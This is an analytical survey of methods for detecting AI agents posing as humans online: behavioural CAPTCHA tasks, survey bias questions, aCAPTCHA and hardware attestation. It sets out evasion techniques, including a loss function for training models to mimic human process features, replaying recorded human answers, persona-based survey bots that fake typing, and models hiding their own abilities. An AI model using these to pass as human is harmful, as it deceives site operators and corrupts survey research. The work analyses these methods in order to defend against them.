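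On one task, an ordinary image-grid CAPTCHA, agents and people did equally well but clicked differently. The features include whether successive clicks follow the order of the grid, how often they change direction, and how many extra squares the visitor selects.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards, two of which are less risky than the others. "Win-stay" is how often the player returns to a deck after winning from it, and "lose-shift" is how often the player leaves a deck after a loss. Two players can finish with the same winnings even if one switched after every loss and the other never did. In memory tasks, people repeating a string of digits tend to do better at the beginning and end than in the middle, and they sometimes swap two digits, so the position and type of errors are informative even if the number of errors is not.

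For each task, the researchers trained a random forest, a classifier in which many small decision trees vote, and tested it on runs it had not seen. On the 13 tasks where agents' scores matched people's, these classifiers reached a mean AUC of 0.88 from the process features, compared with 0.55 from the scores alone. On the other 17 tasks the process features gave 0.87, so they were about as informative whether or not the agents performed as well as people.

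With an AUC of 0.88, a site willing to turn away 1% of real people would catch only about 25% of agents using one such task, assuming the classifier's ratings of people and agents form two bell curves of equal width. Five tasks that gave independent evidence would catch about 92%, but they could take a visitor five minutes. The tasks may also not be independent. When Rmus and colleagues pooled the features of three tasks, the AUC was 0.89, though this classifier faced a more varied set of machines.

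Some of the measured difference between people and agents may come from the instructions. In the Information Sampling Task, players uncover numbered tiles before judging which of two rows has the higher values. The researchers told people that they would lose points for each tile they uncovered and should keep the loss low. The published prompt for the agents does not mention losing points, although the screenshots may have shown it. In a task about choosing between money now and money later, the researchers invited people to choose whichever they preferred but asked the agents to "reason about the tradeoff". An attacker could remove differences of this kind by rewording a prompt. The prompts also did not ask the agents to pass as human, so the experiment measured how agents behave when they have no reason to disguise themselves.

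Agrawal reports a more striking difference between how models and people solve a task. On Google's image grids, the same three models solved between 23% and 56% of challenges in which every square was a separate picture. They solved at most 2% of those in which one object stretched across several squares, although people find these easier. Agrawal infers that agents process the grid as nine separate pictures, while people see one scene. But Rmus and colleagues included both formats in their battery and found no statistically significant difference between agents' results and people's. Because the failure disappeared with a different set of pictures, it is a weak basis for a lasting test.

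### Do more able models come closer to people?

All three agents are now out of date. In September 2026, according to 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 passed all 48 levels of a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs, with tasks such as drawing a perfect circle and parking a car. This shows that a newer model can do such tasks, but not whether it does them the way a person would.

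Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* uses the May experiment to argue that the leading models behave less like people than small ones do. The comparison covers three tasks, the third of which is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, where players match cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. The table gives each model's distance from people in standard deviations (the absolute value of Cohen's d), averaged over the features of each task. Zero would mean that the model's averages are the same as people's.

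| Model | Information Sampling | Iowa Gambling | Wisconsin Card Sorting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 3.32 | 0.48 | 1.65 |

The small Qwen model has the lowest average, but on each of the three tasks a different large model came closer to people than Qwen did. Claude's poor average comes mostly from the card decks. There is no sign in these figures that greater ability makes a model more humanlike, and little evidence that it makes one less so.

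Better evidence comes from *CogBattery*, a university study with a much larger panel of models. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models, from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters, and compared each model with the people in published studies. Larger models generally scored higher, and the main dimension on which the models' scores varied had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. But larger models were not consistently closer to people. On seven of the tasks, more than 70% of the models were more than one human standard deviation from the human average.

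The individual tasks show why there is no single trend. In a go/no-go task, which requires a response to one colour and restraint at another, people responded wrongly on 21% of the no-go trials. The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters never did. Here, improvement made the models more accurate than people and so less like them. In the 2-back task, which asks whether a letter matches the one two places earlier, people raised a false alarm for 7% of ordinary letters. The rate was 26 percentage points higher for the full panel of models and 35 points higher for the nine large ones, though the second figure is rough because it comes from so few models.

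The Stroop task showed the opposite pattern. A conflict between word and colour raised people's error rate by 5 percentage points and the average model's by 37, but the nine large models were within about 4 points of people. This also appears inconsistent with Roundtable's demonstration, which presents machines as unaffected by the conflict. Both may be right, because the demonstration measures speed and Hou and colleagues measured accuracy, but a designer cannot assume which way machines will differ from people.

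These results support the company's modest claim, that general ability and likeness to people are separate, better than its prediction that scaling will only widen the gap. They are limited as evidence about websites because Hou and colleagues tested no closed models and no people on the text versions, and left out timing and movement, on which commercial detectors rely heavily.

### Training a model to behave like a person

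An attacker can use any feature that separates people from machines as a training target, without waiting to see where scaling leads. Rmus and colleagues tried this on the three tasks in the table. They first trained a classifier to tell the 97 people from eight ordinary models, then measured the share of an imitator's runs that it rated as more likely human than not. That share was 0% for Claude and Gemini and 7.6% for GPT-5.

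Centaur, the model trained on more than ten million human choices, reached 44%. Cognitive scientists built it from Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters, to predict how people behave in experiments, not to deceive anyone. Research into simulating people thus gives attackers tools, as computer vision research gave them tools against CAPTCHAs.

Rmus and colleagues then trained five open models of different sizes to imitate single actions. Each model learned to predict a real player's next choice from the game so far. On average, 42% of runs passed. This method is inherently flawed because a model can predict each choice quite well but be slightly too likely to repeat itself each time, and over a whole game these small errors add up to a pattern unlike a person's.

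The next step was to train on the process features themselves. During training, a model adjusts its parameters to reduce a number called the loss. The researchers used

L = L_CE + λ Σ_k w_k [(f_k − μ_k) / σ_k]²

The first term, L_CE, is high when the model gives a low probability to the choice the person made, so training on it alone amounts to imitating single actions. The sum adds a penalty for each process feature k, where f_k is the feature's value in the model's run, and μ_k and σ_k are its mean and standard deviation among people. Dividing by σ_k makes a deviation count more when people vary little. The weight w_k emphasises features that are slow to improve, and λ sets the balance between the two parts of the loss.

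One of the features for the Iowa Gambling Task is "stickiness", the tendency to draw again from the deck just used. Suppose the model has just drawn from deck C and now gives the four decks probabilities of 0.15 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.45 for D. Its stickiness on this trial is 0.30, the probability of choosing C again. The calculation uses this probability rather than the deck the model draws from next because, unlike an all-or-nothing draw, the probability changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so the training procedure can use it to work out which way to adjust them.

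The game's stickiness is then the mean of its trial values. In a hypothetical four-trial game, the first trial has no value because no trial precedes it, and the other three might have values of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40, for a mean of 0.40. If people averaged 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the model's stickiness would be one standard deviation too low and its penalty, before weighting, would be 1. Raising its stickiness to 0.52 would cut the penalty to 0.04.

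The results depended on how much the trainers knew about the test. The table gives the average share of runs that passed as human.

| Imitator | Known features | Withheld features, same task | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | not tested |
| Models trained on single actions | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Models trained on process features | 66% | 39% | 20% |

With known features, the pass rate for feature training ranged from 45% to 90.5%. The largest model had the highest rate, even though it was not especially like a person. It was 0.40 standard deviations from people on average, about as far as Centaur, while the smallest model came within 0.06 and passed only 74% of the time. This is probably because the classifier had learned to separate people from eight particular machines, so a machine that differs from those eight can pass without being close to people. Adding imitators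 to the classifier's training might well help it detect such a machine, but it could still miss a new kind of imitator.

The attack needed only a single graphics processor, at most 180 training steps and recordings of about 50 people. A process test can therefore be quite vulnerable to imitation training even when it is independent of general ability.

How exposed the test is depends largely on the last column of the table. The low rates there come from models trained on one task and tested on another, so they do not show what a model could do after training on hundreds. Centaur, which was trained on more than 160 experiments, held up better on withheld features than the average model trained on the task's other features. Rmus and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks together might capture what human behaviour has in common across them. If that works, the main obstacle to imitation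 will shrink.

### Keeping the test secret or changing it

Roundtable answers that the test holds as long as the AI has no information about how the site will evaluate it. The figures in the table suggest that keeping the features secret is the weaker part of this defence. Training models only on single actions required no knowledge of the features, and 42% of those models' runs passed. Changing the task reduced the imitators' success far more than hiding the features did.

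Secrecy is also hard to keep. A commenter on timshell's (2026) forum post about Roundtable's work pointed out that detection scripts run in the visitor's browser, where attackers can read and evade them. A company can move the scoring to its own servers, but the attacker still sees which signals the script collects and whether each attempt succeeds. Thousands of these results could serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, as CAPTCHA grading programs already do.

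A stream of new tasks is more promising, and Rmus and colleagues propose generating them automatically. This would be more work for an operator than refreshing CAPTCHAs, because software can generate a new puzzle and its answer but not the way people will behave when they attempt it. The operator has to record real people on each new task before it can recognise an unusual visitor, and the sample has to include old people, disabled people and people on phones. Ninety-seven participants from one platform are too few for that. Each new task also has to call for different behaviour, since putting new pictures on the four decks would not change stickiness.

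Needing recordings also slows attackers, because they cannot train on a task before it appears. A site that changes its tasks every week might stay ahead of someone who takes a month to collect games and train a model. It would still have to limit retries, because at a pass rate of 20%, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. The pass rates in the table also depend on the threshold used, where a run passes if the classifier gives it a more than 50% probability of being human. A site that wants to avoid rejecting real people would set a more lenient threshold and admit more imitators.

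### What deployed detectors measure

Roundtable accepts that shops won't make customers play card games before they pay, so its product watches how visitors type, click and scroll through an ordinary page. People type in uneven bursts and overshoot buttons before correcting the movement, while agents often paste text in one go and move the pointer in straight lines. The company hopes to link such habits to behaviour in laboratory tasks, but the 30-task experiment did not test that link, because its agents returned coordinates and another program did the clicking. A short script can add delays, typing errors and a wobbling pointer without modelling how people think. Roundtable replies that fraudsters will find other methods cheaper than a convincing simulation. That may be true for a low-value account but not for a bank transfer.

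Widely used products rely less on behaviour than their descriptions suggest. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 returns a score from 0.0 (probably a bot) to 1.0 (probably a person), and each site chooses its own threshold, which can be stricter for a login than for a comment, as Agentpedia explains. Turnstile, from the internet company Cloudflare, replaces picture puzzles with browser fingerprinting (checking technical details of the browser) and small cryptographic puzzles that the browser solves by itself, according to UNU, the United Nations University. Neither check reveals much about the user's mind. UNU also notes that free tools can alter a browser's code so that its fingerprint looks like that of a person's browser, so evading this part of the check requires no progress in AI.

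Agrawal describes testing Operator, an early OpenAI agent, against reCAPTCHA v3. Operator clicked the exact centre of every button and pasted its text, and Google's system rated it as human with high confidence. Agrawal concludes that such systems actually rely on the browser, the network address and the cookie history. One demonstration cannot establish how Google weighs its signals, but it shows that an agent can behave in an obviously mechanical way and still be rated as human.

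Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* is a broader test of five detectors, including the company's own. It used five web tasks, among them a sign-up form and a product review, and three kinds of bot: simple scripts, tools that take over a real browser, and AI agents. Each detector was tested on 150 sessions, ten for each pairing of task and bot type. Roundtable's product caught about 87%. reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, a rival CAPTCHA service, came next; both use behaviour as well as device data. Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro, which rely mainly on the device and the network, came last, and the lowest rate was 33%. The company says device checks can catch simple scripts with fake browsers but work less well against agents in real ones. The agent built into ChatGPT got past reCAPTCHA v3 on the sign-up form, but Roundtable's system flagged it.

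The gap between the top and bottom detectors is too large to be chance, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform against a determined attacker. Only a third of the sessions involved AI agents, and all the bots ran in their default configurations. The hCaptcha figure is too high, because Roundtable usually counted a session as caught if hCaptcha merely displayed a challenge, and most agents that attempted the challenges could easily solve them. Roundtable also did not measure how often each detector mistook a person for a bot, so a detector that flagged everybody would have scored 100%.

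A competitor's test in October 2026 has the same weakness. Resemble AI, a company that sells detection models, reported that six widely used tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of agents built to hide their automation, while its own behavioural model caught at least 98.8%. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that the company published neither a sample size nor an error rate on humans. Roundtable and Resemble AI each found their own product best, but their figures cannot be compared directly because Roundtable's cover simple scripts as well as agents, while Resemble AI's cover only agents built to hide their automation.

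### What the site has to record

Mistaking humans for bots matters because many people do not behave like the average visitor. A password manager pastes text instantly. Cloudflare cites a visually impaired person using a screen reader and employees whose company routes their traffic through a proxy. A tremor changes the path of a pointer, and dictation software removes typing rhythm. Someone who fails a CAPTCHA knows it and can ask for another, but a person with a low behavioural score may find only that a payment does not go through.

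Recognising people by their behaviour reduces their privacy. BioCatch, whose software three of the four largest American banks use, collects 3,000 behavioural parameters per session across 17 billion sessions a month, according to Agrawal. Resemble AI's product records pointer movement, click timing, scrolling, touches and typing rhythm, along with the visitor's language, time zone, screen size, graphics hardware and the page they came from, and sends all of it to the company's servers for scoring, according to Rijo.

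Roundtable presents its method as less invasive than biometric scans or tracking cookies. It requires no eye scan, but typing rhythm differs between people, so a record detailed enough to show that somebody is human may also identify them. On a forum where people write under pseudonyms, such a record could link two accounts that their owner wanted to keep separate. Shorter recordings would reduce that risk but also weaken the test, because small differences between people and machines can be detected reliably only over many observations.

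Stored recordings are also dangerous because attackers could use them to train a machine to imitate people. An attacker would have to recruit people to get such recordings for the card games, but detection companies already hold more recordings of typing and pointer movement than any attacker could gather, and a single leak would expose them.

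## Cognitive-bias questions for online surveys

A survey consists of questions, so a researcher can hide a test for bots among them without recording anyone's typing or pointer movements. Survey companies have long included attention checks, such as an instruction to pick "strongly agree" on a certain line. These catch simple bots that answer at random and people who click without reading. But these checks test ability, and language models now pass them.

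Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, demonstrated this with an AI survey-taker built on OpenAI's o4-mini. The program has two layers. The first reads the survey page, turns any sound or pictures into text and enters the answers. It waits for a plausible reading time, moves the pointer along a human-looking path and types one key at a time, making and correcting mistakes. The second layer, the language model, chooses the answers. For each survey it plays an invented person with a particular age, sex, race, education, income, party and home state. It also sees that person's earlier answers, which helps it stay consistent. For example, an 88-year-old with three children does not report spending weekends at their football matches. The instructions are about 500 words long and contain no advice on particular questions.

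Westwood gave 20 attention checks from the research literature to 300 of these invented people. The model made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. Westwood tested only the answering layer, to save time, so the pass rate does not show whether the typing and pointer movements would also pass. Completing a survey this way costs about 5 cents, and a participant might earn $1.50 for it. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls, averaging about 1,600 respondents, in the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign.

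Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood had overstated the case and conflated distinct risks. One member of the group works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. The best measurements of how often AI agents answer online surveys come from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave a survey containing 12 tests to respondents on seven platforms and, for comparison, to 211 people in person. The five most effective tests together flagged 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6.0% of respondents on Prolific and 41.0% on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Some of the flagged online respondents may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers.

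### Eleven questions with no pass mark

*Just Be Human* (Dgani, Geva and Goldstein, November 2026) proposes a test that does not require correct answers. It uses 11 questions that psychologists devised to study cognitive biases, the systematic ways in which people's judgements depart from logic or statistics. The researchers recruited 1,000 people through Prolific and kept the answers of 914. Most of those excluded took more than 15 minutes or failed an attention check. The researchers compared the human answers with 2,574 sets of answers from 12 language models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-6 Astra, and from a rebuilt version of Westwood's answering layer.

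One question begins, "I randomly drew the number 65", and then asks what percentage of the countries in the United Nations are African. The number is irrelevant, but people who don't know the answer tend to guess closer to it, a bias called anchoring. When the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the question in 1974, the median guess was 45% among people shown 65 and 25% among people shown 10. The true figure is about 28%, which a language model can recall from its training data.

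Respondents can also be asked how many different committees of two can be formed from ten people. Few people remember the formula, so most estimate, and the median estimate in 1974 was 70. The correct answer is 10 × 9 / 2 = 45, which any current model can work out. A respondent who answers 40% to the earlier question and 60 to this one therefore looks human, while one who answers 28% and 45 looks like a machine, although a well-informed person could also give those answers.

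Other questions have no right answer. One offers a choice between losing $800 for certain and an 85% chance of losing $1,000. The gamble costs $850 on average, but people often take it in the hope of losing nothing. A single answer is weak evidence of whether a person or a model gave it, so a detector has to learn how often each group chooses each option. Dgani and colleagues found that the size and form of the difference between people and models varied by question.

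Their detector is a random forest with standard settings. It receives only the answers, without timing data or labels showing which answers are biased. To see how it would handle an unfamiliar machine, the researchers trained it 13 times, each time leaving out one of the 13 systems and a thirteenth of the people, and tested it on the system and people left out. The mean AUC was 0.993, the lowest for any system was 0.982, and the AUC for Westwood's system was 0.983. With only the three most informative questions, the mean was still 0.993.

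By the ceiling formula, an AUC of 0.983 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.82, so Westwood's system answered these questions very differently from humans even when playing an invented person. This was true even though Dgani and colleagues had made the system a little harder to detect. The original instructions let it answer "I don't know", and 84 of its 200 invented people did so at least once, while none of the real people did. Because this would have exposed the system, the researchers removed the option and collected the answers again. They also kept asking Gemini 3.6 Flash a question about university funding until it gave direct answers, because it had declined to choose in 90% of its first attempts.

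Greater ability did not make the models harder to detect. The researchers trained the detector on nine older models and tested it on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, where it achieved an AUC of 0.991. This agrees with the evidence from laboratory tasks that a model can become more able without becoming more like a person. However, the researchers did not ask these models to pose as people.

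The supplement also gives the share of people wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of machines.

| How the researchers tested the detector | 11 questions | Best 5 | Best 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each system left out in turn | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Trained on older models, tested on three newer ones | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| The same, without older models from the tested model's maker | 2.6% | 3.2% | 2.9% |

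The last row is the most relevant to a model from a company new to the detector. Its figures are still somewhat optimistic, because they use whatever threshold catches the tested model 95% of the time. A survey company has to choose its threshold before it encounters a new model, so it might catch that model less often.

### How many of those flagged are people

Even if a test wrongly flags only 2% of people, they can make up a large share of the respondents it flags, because most respondents are people. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 respondents are machines and that the test catches 95% of the machines. It flags 475 of the 500 machines and 190 of the 9,500 people, so about 29% of the 665 flagged respondents are human. If only 1% of respondents are machines, the same test flags 95 machines and 198 people, so about two thirds of those flagged are human.

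A researcher who only deletes the flagged answers can accept this. In the first case, deletion removes 2% of the people and reduces the machines' share of the sample from 5% to 0.3%. But a platform that refuses to pay flagged respondents, or closes their accounts, would punish 190 people for giving unusual answers.

Deleting responses can still distort the results if the people wrongly flagged have something in common. People who know the membership of the United Nations or remember how to count possible committees are more likely to answer like a machine. The filter may therefore remove well-informed and numerate people more often than others, which would matter in a survey about economic policy. Attention checks and logic puzzles tend to have the opposite bias, and Westwood warns that harder puzzles would screen out people with less education and those answering in a second language.

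The same arithmetic applies to the platform figures from Zhang and colleagues. Suppose their tests catch every machine and wrongly flag 2.4% of people online, as they did in person. On Prolific, where 6.0% of respondents were flagged, about 3.7% of respondents would then be machines, and nearly 40% of those flagged would be people. The true share of machines there could be zero, because the difference between 6.0% and 2.4% is not statistically significant in samples of about 200. On MTurk, the same calculation makes about 40% of respondents machines and fewer than 4% of those flagged people, so a flag is much stronger evidence of a machine there than on Prolific.

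### An attacker who has read the questions

None of the 13 systems had been prepared for these questions. Westwood developed the survey-taker's instructions before Dgani and colleagues published their test, and acknowledges never calibrating its answers against a large human sample. The supplement to *Just Be Human* now prints the wording of all 11 questions, so an attacker can prepare a system for them.

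The simplest attack is to copy people's answers. Dgani and colleagues paid their participants £1.35 each, so at that rate an attacker could collect a thousand sets of answers for £1,350 plus the platform's fee. Each bot would then submit one real person's complete set. These answers would follow the same distribution as other people's, so the total variation distance would be zero, and no detector that used only the answers could do better than guessing. A survey company could look for repeated identical sets, but the attacker could slightly change a few of the numerical guesses.

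An attacker could also draw each answer separately from the range of human answers to that question. The resulting set would lack any connections that exist between one person's answers. For example, someone who correctly counts 45 committees may also be more likely to know the share of African countries. A detector could learn to detect the absence of such connections, but this would have helped this detector little, because it could already identify the models from their individual answers.

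Neither attack needs a better AI model or the training on process features that Rmus and colleagues used to imitate card players. A table of recorded answers is enough to defeat a fixed list of questions. The study gives good evidence that the questions catch machines whose operators have not prepared for them, including new models and one with a persona. It gives no evidence about operators who have recorded human answers, and the mathematics implies that their machines can pass as human.

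An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how much preparation can matter. They invited experts to build agents that could take their survey undetected. Six agents came from designers who had not seen the tests, and the tests caught them on every completed run. The seventh designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. For legal reasons, that agent did not try to evade reCAPTCHA, but the other four tests never caught it. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to earn $1. The researchers conclude that such an agent could not make money. A political attacker might accept the loss, and a simpler agent could look up 11 stored answers at almost no extra cost.

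Dgani and colleagues suggest rotating the questions and changing their wording, which could work well because people's answers depend heavily on the wording. In 1974, replacing 65 with 10 lowered the median guess about African countries by 20 percentage points, so a similar change would make an attacker's recorded answers wrong. As with new behavioural tasks, the survey company would first have to collect fresh human answers, but it could start before the attacker. A model that could predict how people answer unfamiliar questions would remove that advantage, and Centaur is an early attempt at one.

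Questions that ask for written answers are harder to defeat with a table. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) compared nine survey-taking agents with 3,242 people. The agents' written answers, including the words they associated with "artificial intelligence", differed from people's far more than their ratings or timing did. Numerical ratings of trust in AI and similar attitudes barely separated the groups, so ordinary survey questions cannot replace carefully chosen ones. But agents using large commercial models came closer to human writing than those using small open ones (a median distance of 16 to 17, compared with 21), which suggests that better models may weaken the test. The researchers had not trained any of the agents on human answers, and doing so might bring them closer still.

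### Hiding ability and showing it

A wrong or slow answer never proves that the respondent is a person, because a machine can give a wrong answer when it could give the right one, and it can delay its reply. But no person can read a page in one second, so if a respondent does, a machine must have taken part.

Some survey researchers look for such signs with "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for nearly everyone else. Westwood's survey-taker was given six of them, including translating into Mandarin, solving a calculus problem and writing Fortran code. It declined 97.7% of the time, with excuses that varied to suit its persona. Most of its few attempts came when the persona had a postgraduate degree.

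Completing such a task is much stronger evidence about whether a respondent is a machine than declining it. Suppose 5% of respondents are agents that complete the task 2.3% of the time, as Westwood's did, and one person in a thousand completes it. A respondent who completes it then has a 55% probability of being a machine. For one who declines, the probability falls only from 5% to 4.9%. A researcher who catches no machines this way has learned almost nothing about how many are present.

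Success at a task is weak evidence that a respondent is a machine if too many people can also do it. In *Bot or Human?* (2023), an early study of questions for detecting ChatGPT, 6% of people completed a memory task meant to be beyond them, and 2% completed a calculation task. If 5% of respondents were machines and all of them completed the memory task, slightly more than half of those who completed it would be people. A harder task would exclude nearly all unaided people, but a respondent who passed could still be a person using a chatbot in another window. For many surveys, that is a reason to reject the answer anyway, because the researcher wants to know what the person thinks.

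In practice, machines often fail to hide what they can do. *Are they human?* (Schug and Lake, 2026) proposes detecting language models by testing for the limits of human memory, and *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can work. The researchers in the second study asked 50 people and nine models to repeat strings of digits. People managed 6.88 digits on average, while every model repeated all 20. Telling the models to behave like participants in a psychology experiment changed nothing on this task, and reminding them that people have limited memories helped only a few. The researchers found no evidence that stronger models such as GPT-5.4 simulated human memory better than weaker ones.

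Wang and colleagues then limited the models' memory. Their program lets a model read the material and save at most four short notes, then makes it answer from those notes alone. The scores became much more like people's, especially on tasks such as repeating digits, although the models did not always forget the same things people do. The researchers wanted realistic simulated students, but someone cheating on a survey could use the same method. A test of excess ability therefore catches careless operators, and how many others it misses depends on how much effort they put into hiding their models' ability.

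### A test that AI progress strengthens

A test for abilities beyond a human's is much more reliable when machines benefit from showing what they can do. Some websites are now meant only for AI agents, such as Moltbook, a social network where agents post and vote. A test there has to detect people pretending to be agents, and people cannot match an agent's speed.

In *ACAPTCHA*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed an entry test for such sites. In each of three rounds, the server sends a dense technical story, averaging about 500 words, and asks a question with a short answer. Later stories refer back to earlier ones, so the agent has to remember them. The stories scatter the relevant facts and include plausible but false conclusions to keep simple programs from finding the answer by keyword search. The agent must answer each question correctly within 15 seconds.

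The researchers estimate that a person would need at least 148 seconds per round. Reading the average story at a normal speed takes 136 seconds, typing a long answer takes 11, and the decision takes a fraction of a second. They tested no people. The estimate is not the strict minimum they call it, because someone who skimmed the story and copied the answer might beat it. But the time limit would fail on average stories only if a person could finish in about a tenth of the estimated time.

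The tested agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, took a median of 7.1 seconds per round. It stayed within the time limit in 18 of 20 sessions but passed at most 13. The test stops at the first failure, and the researchers recorded only 47 of a possible 60 rounds, so at least seven sessions must have ended before the third round. The test is currently better at excluding unaided people than at admitting agents.

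Better AI should correct that weakness. More accurate models will fail fewer rounds, and faster ones will let the site shorten the time limit or lengthen the stories, while people's reading speed stays the same. aCAPTCHA therefore gets stronger as AI improves, unlike an ordinary CAPTCHA.

A survey company cannot use this test in reverse to admit only people, because an agent could pass as human by waiting two minutes and then giving a wrong answer. aCAPTCHA also does not keep out a person who owns an agent, because that person can let the agent take the entry test and then write the posts by hand.

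## Security keys and attested devices: checking the hardware

Puzzles, card games and survey questions all test something the visitor produces, so a program that learns to produce the same thing passes. In 2021 Cloudflare tried to avoid this by asking visitors to touch a security key, a small device that plugs into a computer and is already used by some people to log in. The key computes digital signatures with a secret number stored inside it, and a program without that number cannot forge them. The site has to trust the company that made the key.

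### A touch instead of a puzzle

Cloudflare called the scheme Cryptographic Attestation of Personhood, and *Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs* (Meunier) describes how it works. When a visitor clicks "I am human", the site sends a challenge, a string of characters it has not used before. The visitor plugs in the key, or holds it against a phone, and touches it. The key signs the challenge and returns the signature with a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for the public key needed to check the signature. Cloudflare checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates to the manufacturer's root certificate. Cloudflare can verify the roots by hand because there are so few manufacturers.

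The challenge is new each time, so a recorded signature cannot be reused later. According to *Let The Right One In* (Whalen, Meunier and colleagues, 2022), Cloudflare also put the time and details of the visitor's browser into the challenge to stop a script from reusing the response elsewhere. To protect privacy, the scheme relies on an industry rule that at least 100,000 devices share the same attestation key, so Cloudflare can see which batch a device belongs to but not which device it is. Meunier concedes that some manufacturers have not followed the rule.

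Whalen and colleagues tested the scheme on a public demonstration page. Successful visitors took 10.6 seconds on average, compared with 24.5 seconds for picture puzzles in Cloudflare's logs. But only 48.5% of the 1,896 sessions succeeded, mainly because many combinations of device, operating system and browser did not work. A Mac's fingerprint reader, for instance, worked with Safari but not with Chrome. Most visitors probably came from Cloudflare's technical blog, so the general public might have had even more trouble. The researchers concluded that sites should offer the scheme as an alternative but not require it.

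A more basic objection is that the key detects a touch but not who or what made it. Meunier raised this in the original announcement, with the example of a drinking bird, a toy that repeatedly dips its beak into a glass. Placed beside a key, it could pass the test all day. Meunier replied that the bird could work no faster than the key produces signatures, which is slower than professional CAPTCHA-solving services, and that Cloudflare's other defences would remain in place. When an outsider later published a test of the scheme's security, Cloudflare similarly answered that the scheme still makes an attack more expensive than ordinary CAPTCHAs do.

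Meunier's reply compares speeds, but an attacker cares more about price. At one touch every five seconds, the time Meunier gives for a person, a single key passes 17,280 times a day. Porcelli (2026) notes in *Clear Human Web* that by 2010 people were solving CAPTCHAs for as little as one dollar per thousand. At that price, a day's touches are worth about $17, so a key and a small motor costing $50 together would pay for themselves in three days. This is hard to notice because the shared attestation key hides how often any one device has passed.

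Cloudflare soon extended the scheme to the face and fingerprint sensors in phones and laptops (*More devices, fewer CAPTCHAs, happier users*). Whalen and colleagues consider these sensors resistant to a mechanical finger, but a device's owner can still unlock it for a program.

### Tying a message to a keystroke

A touch at sign-up also doesn't show what happens afterwards. A person can open an email account by hand and let a program send spam from it. In 2009, *Not-a-Bot*, by Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, had already proposed a way to check each message separately to stop botnets, networks of infected computers that send spam without their owners' knowledge.

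Their system adds a small program called the attester, which runs underneath the operating system, out of reach of viruses, and monitors the keyboard and mouse directly. A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) releases the attester's signing key only if nobody has altered the attester's code. To send a message, an email program gives the attester a hash, a short code computed from the full text. The attester signs the hash if someone pressed a key or clicked the mouse within the last second. Changing one word of the message would invalidate the signature. The receiving server checks that the signature is valid and that it has not received the same one before.

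A virus can wait until the owner types and then request a signature for its own spam. To limit this, the attester signs at most one email per second, or 3,600 in an hour of continuous typing, and none while the owner is asleep. Bots at the time sent tens of thousands of messages within a few hours.

Gummadi and colleagues estimated the effect by combining a month of keyboard and mouse records from 328 volunteers at the chip maker Intel with recorded bot traffic. They assumed the bots would time their requests to coincide with as much human activity as possible. The spam that got past a filter fell by more than 92%, with no genuine email lost. The system also identified more than 89% of automated requests in simulated attempts to overload a website, and more than 87% of fraudulent clicks on advertisements. The spam figure depends on a much stricter filter, which the mail provider could use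 only because signed messages got through regardless. A genuine sender without an attester would have lost more mail than before.

These results assume that the computer's owner is careless but honest. Gummadi and colleagues exclude owners who build their own input hardware. A spammer using their own computers could attach a device that imitates a keyboard and types by itself, and would get a signature every second with nobody present.

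The attester also cannot detect who composed the message, so it would sign a chatbot's email as long as someone clicked "Send". Gummadi and colleagues considered comparing the text with the most recent keystrokes, which would have been better evidence that a person had typed it. They decided this was too complicated, because people switch between windows, delete words and paste.

### Who decides which devices count

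Apple's Private Access Tokens don't require a touch. They were introduced in 2022 and are part of iOS 16, macOS 13 and Safari, according to OSnews' *Apple already shipped attestation on the web and we barely noticed*. Apple vouches that the device is genuine, an issuer signs a token that it cannot later recognise (a blind signature), and the site accepts the token instead of showing a puzzle. Because the visitor does nothing, the token is even weaker evidence of a person than a touched key. Porcelli describes such tokens as attesting "the device only".

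Google's 2023 proposal, Web Environment Integrity, drew far more opposition. Before a site showed its content, the browser would have contacted an attestation server, which would have tested the browser and issued a signed token as evidence that the browser was unmodified. The site could then have refused any visitor whose token was missing or came from a server it did not trust.

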